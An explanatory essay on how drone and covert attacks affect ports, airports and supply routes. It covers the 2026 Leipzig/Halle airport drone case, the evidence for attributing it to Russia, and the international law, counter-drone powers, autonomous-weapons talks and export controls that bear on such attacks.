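Most ports, railways and motorways belong to companies, local authorities or state firms that earn nothing from surviving a war. In an investor's opinion piece, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, Stein (2026) urges owners to count the likely cost of attacks and shutdowns when they choose between one large plant and several small ones. A company that did so might build more spare capacity, but it would count only its own losses and not the army's, which may be larger.

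Suppose a spare crane costs $10 million. On average it would save the port $3 million in lost business and save the armed forces $20 million in delays. The port won't buy it, although it is worth more than twice its price to the country. A government grant of a little over $7 million would make the crane worth buying for the port. Commercial property insurance normally excludes war damage, so the port can't pass the risk to an insurer.

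European governments have begun to pay part of the cost. The EU already helps fund bridges, railways and ports that civilians and armed forces share, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed about €17.7 billion for this in 2028–2034, roughly ten times the previous amount. NATO members agreed the same year to spend up to 1.5% of their national income by 2035 on protecting infrastructure and other defence-related needs. Most of this money goes to stronger bridges, longer sidings and better connections, which would help convoys in peacetime too. Spare parts and repair crews are harder to fund because they look idle until an attack, so governments may have to pay port and railway companies to keep them ready.

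## What can be done about covert attacks and by law?

Repair crews and stocks help a port no matter who attacks it. But shooting down a drone or punishing the state that sent it requires legal authority, and punishment also requires identifying the attacker. Small devices make it harder to establish who has that authority and who is responsible, because an attacker can launch one from a field beside an airport, or leave one in a harbour, in a country that is formally at peace. Germany faced this problem in August 2026.

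### The drone at Leipzig/Halle

NATO uses Leipzig/Halle Airport, a cargo hub in eastern Germany, for airlift, and Ukraine's Antonov Airlines flies military supplies from it. Saxony's state press service, Medienservice Sachsen (2026), announced that on the night of August 4 an airport employee had found a drone carrying an explosive device in the cargo area, near the southern runway. Federal police used a robot to make the device safe, according to DW's *Leipzig airport drone attack sets off alarm bells* (2026).

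The suspected target was one of the Ukrainian freighters parked nearby. *The GRU's dud drone* (Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026), a joint investigation by The Insider and the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports that the drone hit the wing of an An-124, failed to explode and fell to the ground. The aircraft was empty but had recently carried ammunition from France. It would have been very hard to replace because factories stopped building the type in 2004. A second drone may have struck a DHL aircraft, and German media later reported a third, also loaded with explosives (Burke and Ford, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack*).

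The attack needed little equipment and some patience. *Personenfahndung nach Drohnenangriff auf Leipzig/Halle* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de, describes a suspected launch site that the federal criminal police found on a path between two villages. By November the police had identified two suspects and were looking for a third person. That person had ridden around the area on an electric bicycle from July 31 to August 4, wearing a thick jacket and gloves in midsummer.

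### How Germany came to blame Russia

Federal prosecutors took over the case within two days. They suspected an attempt to cause an explosion and dangerous interference with air traffic, according to *Bundesanwaltschaft zieht Ermittlungen an sich* (2026). On August 26, ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) cited an American intelligence source who connected the drone to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The German government did not blame Russia until September 1.

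Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt based the conclusion on police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence. Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul added that the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonation system matched those in other Russian operations and in the war against Ukraine. A similar design is weak evidence by itself, since both armies in Ukraine use commercial parts that anyone can buy. Russian officers drew a similar inference about the Khmeimim drones, which proved weak for the same reason. The explosive and detonator are stronger evidence because they are harder to buy, but the government did not publish the intelligence.

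The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) later identified the two suspects as a Russian and a Belarusian. The Russian also had Latvian citizenship, which let him enter the EU freely. Dobrokhotov and Grozev obtained phone records showing that a Russian arms dealer had called him three weeks before the attack. They also published a photograph of the dealer walking in Moscow with a GRU colonel that January. On their own, the call and the photograph show contact but do not establish that anyone ordered the attack.

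Russia denies involvement, and President Vladimir Putin said that somebody had planted the evidence. The German conclusion is probably right, because separate police, intelligence and press inquiries support it and Russia had an obvious reason to attack that aircraft. But the public evidence does not justify as much certainty as the government has expressed, and no court has tested it.

Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, ended the lease of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and tightened entry controls. It also promised to propose more EU sanctions and put more pressure on Russia's "shadow fleet", the old tankers with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil. The full list of measures is in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026). Russia threatened to mirror them, according to Höller's *German government blames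 Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives* (2026).

Many Germans found the response too mild. According to DW's *Russia's hybrid attacks on Germany* (2026), the conservative politician Roderich Kiesewetter wanted Germany to send Taurus cruise missiles to Ukraine and to request consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when threatened. Emily Ferris argues in RUSI's *Leipzig Sabotage* that NATO does not know where its own red lines are, and that Russia is using that uncertainty to expand its activities. She notes that if Russia wanted to frighten Germany out of supporting Ukraine, it failed, because Germany soon announced more military aid.

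Such attacks are still too rare to wear down a transport network. The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (2026) gives a Dutch research centre's count of the operations it could confidently attribute to Russia, about three a month across the continent. German agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but suspicion is a much lower standard than confident attribution. Ferris judges that Russia's attacks are not coordinated enough to disable transport for long.

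### Drones launched from merchant ships

An attacker who launches drones from a ship doesn't need a land route to the target. In July 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published Edwards, O’Loughlin and Bearn's *Russia’s UAV Campaign Over Europe* (2026), which examines 144 suspected drone incidents over 12 NATO countries and Ireland between August 2024 and February 2026. About half involved military sites. The researchers combined ACLED's event data and press reports with interviews and ship tracks from position broadcasts and satellite radar. They judged it "highly likely" that Russia had run a drone campaign over Europe, and "likely" that Russian-linked vessels had launched or recovered drones (The Insider).

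Some accounts overstated the finding. Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (2026) links all 144 incidents to Russian ships. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Shadow Fleet Vessels Play a Role in Drone Incursions in EU* more accurately links a large subset of them.

Dronewatch, a group that investigates drone reports, objected that the case linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe rests mainly on coincidences of time and place, and that nobody had obtained control signals, wreckage or video connecting a particular drone to a particular ship (The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*). In busy seas, many such coincidences can happen by chance. If a Russian-linked ship passes within range of a site on 40% of all days, about 58 of 144 sightings would coincide with a ship by chance. The matches are evidence of a link only if ships were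 nearby more often on days with sightings than on other days.

Many sightings may also be wrong. The few Russian drones that Trouw could confirm were all in countries that border Ukraine (The Moscow Times). Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, adds that only Sweden had directly blamed Moscow for a drone, which came from a Russian spy ship rather than a merchant vessel. Launches from merchant ships are therefore plausible, but much less certain than Russia's role at Leipzig.

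The Institute's report concerns reconnaissance, not attack. In September one newspaper, Spain's El Mundo, reported that Russia was considering launching small attack drones from containers on civilian ships in the Mediterranean, and that the CIA had warned Spain, France and Italy (Militarnyi's *Russia Reportedly Plans to Launch Drones at NATO From Civilian Ships* (2026)).

The law of the sea gives coastal states only limited powers against ships used to launch drones. Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, a ship that launches aircraft loses its right of innocent passage, and the coastal state can act against it. Further out, normally only the country whose flag the ship flies may board it, unless the ship has no valid nationality. When French forces boarded the tanker Boracay in autumn 2025, shortly after the drone sightings over Denmark, prosecutors investigated its doubtful flag and its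 refusal to obey orders, but the tanker sailed again within days.

### Proof, proxies and the threshold of war

A state may answer an "armed attack" with force, but the International Court of Justice reserves that term for serious uses of force. Below that threshold, a government can respond without violence by breaking off ordinary relations or suspending some of its obligations to the state responsible. Germany mostly took steps that any state may take at any time, such as closing a consulate, so it needed much less proof than a military strike would have required.

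The court considered evidence much like Leipzig's in a case about the American retaliation for the mine that damaged the Samuel B. Roberts. The United States argued that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian ship it had seized the year before. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify force, given strong enough proof.

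In its 1986 judgment on the covert mining of Nicaragua's ports, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible because American agents had directed the operation. It did not hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did with American money and training, because the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations. Dobrindt thought that "low-level agents" had probably carried out the Leipzig attack (NV's *Germany blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack*). If hired strangers launched the drone, Russia's legal responsibility would depend on whether its officers had instructed or directed them. Even a clear ruling may achieve little, as the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment and never paid compensation.

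Some lawyers argue that many small attacks might together amount to an armed attack. In the 2003 case, the court considered a series of incidents cumulatively and found that they fell short, but it has not settled the principle. An attacker can therefore hope to stay below the threshold by keeping each act small, which suits a campaign of attrition.

Damage to seabed cables raises the same difficulty. ACLED's *Russia's shadow fleet presents sustained hybrid war threat* describes a Finnish case in which officials found sanctioned Russian steel aboard the suspected ship but have not publicly claimed that the damage was intentional. Criminal prosecution is another option, but the Russian constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens.

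### Who may bring down a drone?

A company that runs a port or airport can usually buy sensors but is not allowed to use most of the weapons that stop drones. Jamming without permission is illegal in most countries because it disrupts other users of the radio spectrum. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one without special authority is a federal crime. The company has to call the police or the armed forces. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers three kilometres in two and a half minutes, so the decision to stop it will come too late unless somebody on site already has permission to act.

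Several governments have tried to shorten the chain of approval for stopping a drone. Germany's constitution separates the police from the army and lets the army use force at home only in narrow circumstances. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly to protect the innocent people on board. That objection does not apply to a drone, which carries nobody, but the limits on the army remain. In late 2025 the cabinet approved one bill to give the federal police explicit power to disable drones and another to let soldiers use weapons against drones in support of the police.

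Germany's cabinet approved another bill in mid-August 2026, shortly after the Leipzig attack, though the bill had been in preparation for months. It would let the intelligence services do more to counter sabotage, including disabling attempts. On September 1, when Germany blamed Russia for the attack, the bill still needed parliament's approval (OPB's *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026)).

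The United States went furthest in expanding who may disable drones. Until December 2025, only a few federal departments could lawfully do so. That month Congress extended the power to state and local police who complete federal training, but not to private port operators. Coordination becomes more important as more people gain this authority, and the laser incidents near El Paso showed that even federal agencies need it.

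Britain took a narrower approach. In early 2026 its government used an Armed Forces Bill to propose letting defence personnel bring down drones, but it designed the powers for military sites. A commercial harbour loading tanks for one week would still depend largely on the police.

The EU regulates drones as products and as air traffic, while its member states decide who may shoot at them. EU rules require many drones to broadcast an identity, which helps police find a careless hobbyist but not a saboteur who leaves the transmitter off. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that Europe's planned "drone wall" should be fully working by the end of 2027. The current proposal does not cover drones launched inside Europe or from the waters off its coast, the two cases at issue here.

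### When may an army attack a port or road?

The main rules on attacks in war come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they accept versions of its basic rules as customary law. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

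A civilian port can become a military objective through its use. A quay where an armoured brigade is unloading clearly qualifies, but a grain silo a kilometre away normally does not, and an attacker may not treat the two as a single target when they are clearly separate. The quay may lose that status within a day if the brigade leaves and nobody plans to unload another there.

Governments disagree about whether trade that pays for a war is a lawful target. The United States counts objects that "sustain" the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, as military objectives. Many other states, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, consider the connection between such trade and the fighting too remote. Ukraine may attack the tanker moorings near Novorossiysk for the income they bring Russia under the American view, but under the narrower one it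 would have to show that the oil itself supplies Russian forces.

Even against a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Small weapons can make this test easier to pass, since a five-kilogram warhead that destroys one fuel lorry endangers fewer people than a bomb. Where practical, the attacker must also choose the means that cause the least civilian harm.

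Attrition makes it harder to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. Hitting one lorry brings only a tiny advantage, so several governments, including Britain and Germany, declared when they joined the protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. If commanders add up the advantage this way, then to be consistent they would have to add up the civilian harm too, including shortages like those in Crimea. Lawyers dispute how much of that indirect harm counts. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, partly because the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the civilian harm was clearly excessive. The warrants suggest that a campaign against infrastructure can be criminal even if some of its targets are lawful.

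Defenders must also keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, which is difficult when an army relies on commercial ports. Dockworkers remain civilians while they unload weapons. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, civilians who drive ammunition to a firing position lose their protection from direct attack, but those who drive it from a factory to a port keep it because that work is too remote from combat. The lorry is a lawful target in both cases, so the driver is still at risk.

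### Mines, and drones that wait

Navies still work under a 1907 convention, written when sea mines exploded on contact. It bans drifting contact mines that stay live for more than an hour after leaving the layer's control, and moored ones that stay live after breaking loose. It also bans laying contact mines off enemy ports solely to stop commercial shipping, but this rule is easy to evade because an attacker can nearly always cite a military aim as well. A state that lays such mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce the danger areas as soon as military needs permit.

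The United States acted in keeping with that duty when it announced the mines at Haiphong before they became active. Russia never joined the convention, but many of its principles bind all states as customary law. In the Nicaragua case, the court also condemned the United States for mining ports without warning.

On land, a 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers mines dropped by aircraft. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are parties. Anti-personnel mines delivered this way must destroy themselves. At most 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Anti-vehicle mines, the kind most relevant to a supply road, need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". An army must also record where it dropped the mines and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit.

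The Ottawa treaty of 1997 goes further and bans anti-personnel mines completely. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no procedure for that. The treaty never covered anti-vehicle or sea mines, but the withdrawals could still lengthen road closures in a future war, because an army can lay anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle ones to slow the crews that clear them.

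The 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode because a person or vehicle is present, close or touching it. Whether a drone that has landed beside a road fits this definition depends mostly on who or what decides that it attacks:

| Waiting device | What triggers the attack | Probable legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Buried anti-vehicle mine | weight or magnetism | a mine under the 1996 protocol |
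| Landed drone with a pilot watching | the pilot's decision | not a mine, but the general rules on targets apply |
| Landed drone that attacks any passing vehicle | its own sensors | arguably a mine |
| Landed drone that attacks any passing person | its own sensors | arguably an anti-personnel mine, banned for Ottawa members |
| Underwater drone waiting off a port | its own sensors | close to a sea mine, but the 1907 text covers only contact mines |

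Civilians who have to use a road face the same hazard from these drones as from mines, so there is a strong case for requiring the same records, warnings and expiry dates for both. No court has ruled on the question. An army could object that its drone flies to the target while a mine stays put, but some weapons that armies already call mines launch a charge at vehicles passing nearby. A better objection is that a drone with good software selects a type of vehicle rather than reacting to whatever comes by, but the hazard to civilians is still the same.

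### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the same UN convention as the 1996 mines protocol. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference of the convention's members scheduled for November 2026 in Geneva. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

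Most states want binding rules. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for the talks to finish their work with future negotiations in mind. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. Supporters generally favour banning weapons that nobody can control or predict and regulating the rest. They argue that a machine cannot weigh civilian harm and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people.

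The United States and Russia argue that existing law already covers these weapons. American officials add that better sensors could reduce mistakes. India has also considered a treaty premature. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, abstained when the General Assembly passed a similar resolution by 166 votes to 3 in 2024. A country that depends on drones to hold off a larger army has reason to fear rules that its opponent may ignore.

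The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limiting how long and over what area they operate. Bridges and commercial ports become military targets only through their use, purpose or location, so a machine could not choose them on its own. A person could still enter a bridge's coordinates and send a drone there, which is how most long-range drones already work. The limits on duration would matter more than the limits on targets, because they would cover weapons designed to wait for months.

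### Can export controls reach cheap parts?

The main international agreement on missile exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, restricts sales of complete drones that can fly 300 kilometres or more. It does little about the ordinary motors, cameras and chips inside smaller ones. Since 2022 the United States, the EU and their partners have banned the sale of many such parts to Russia, but traders in other countries resell them. In 2026 Russia was aiming to build up to a thousand Geran-2 drones a day. Finished goods can be smuggled too. Dobrokhotov and Grozev describe a Russian company that supplied the National Guard with an illegally imported system that turned out to be a cheap Chinese product.

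Controls can still make drones more expensive. Suppose that parts make up 40% of the price of a $35,000 drone and that smuggling raises their cost by half. The drone then costs $42,000, and a budget that bought ten a day now buys about eight. In the earlier port example, with nine in ten drones stopped and six hours lost per hit, availability would rise from 80% to 83%. The gain for one port is small, but the same controls apply to every target.

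China's position matters more than any Western government's because Chinese factories dominate the market for small drones and their parts. China tightened export controls on some of these products in 2024. The controls also affect Ukraine and Western manufacturers, so they can put pressure on both sides of a war.

Explosives are easier to track than motors because fewer people have a legitimate use for them. After terrorists bombed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, governments agreed to make manufacturers add a chemical to plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. According to aero.de, investigators found the same type of explosive on the Leipzig drone as was used at Lockerbie. Such controls can hamper criminals and militant groups, but a state's intelligence service can take what it needs from military stocks.
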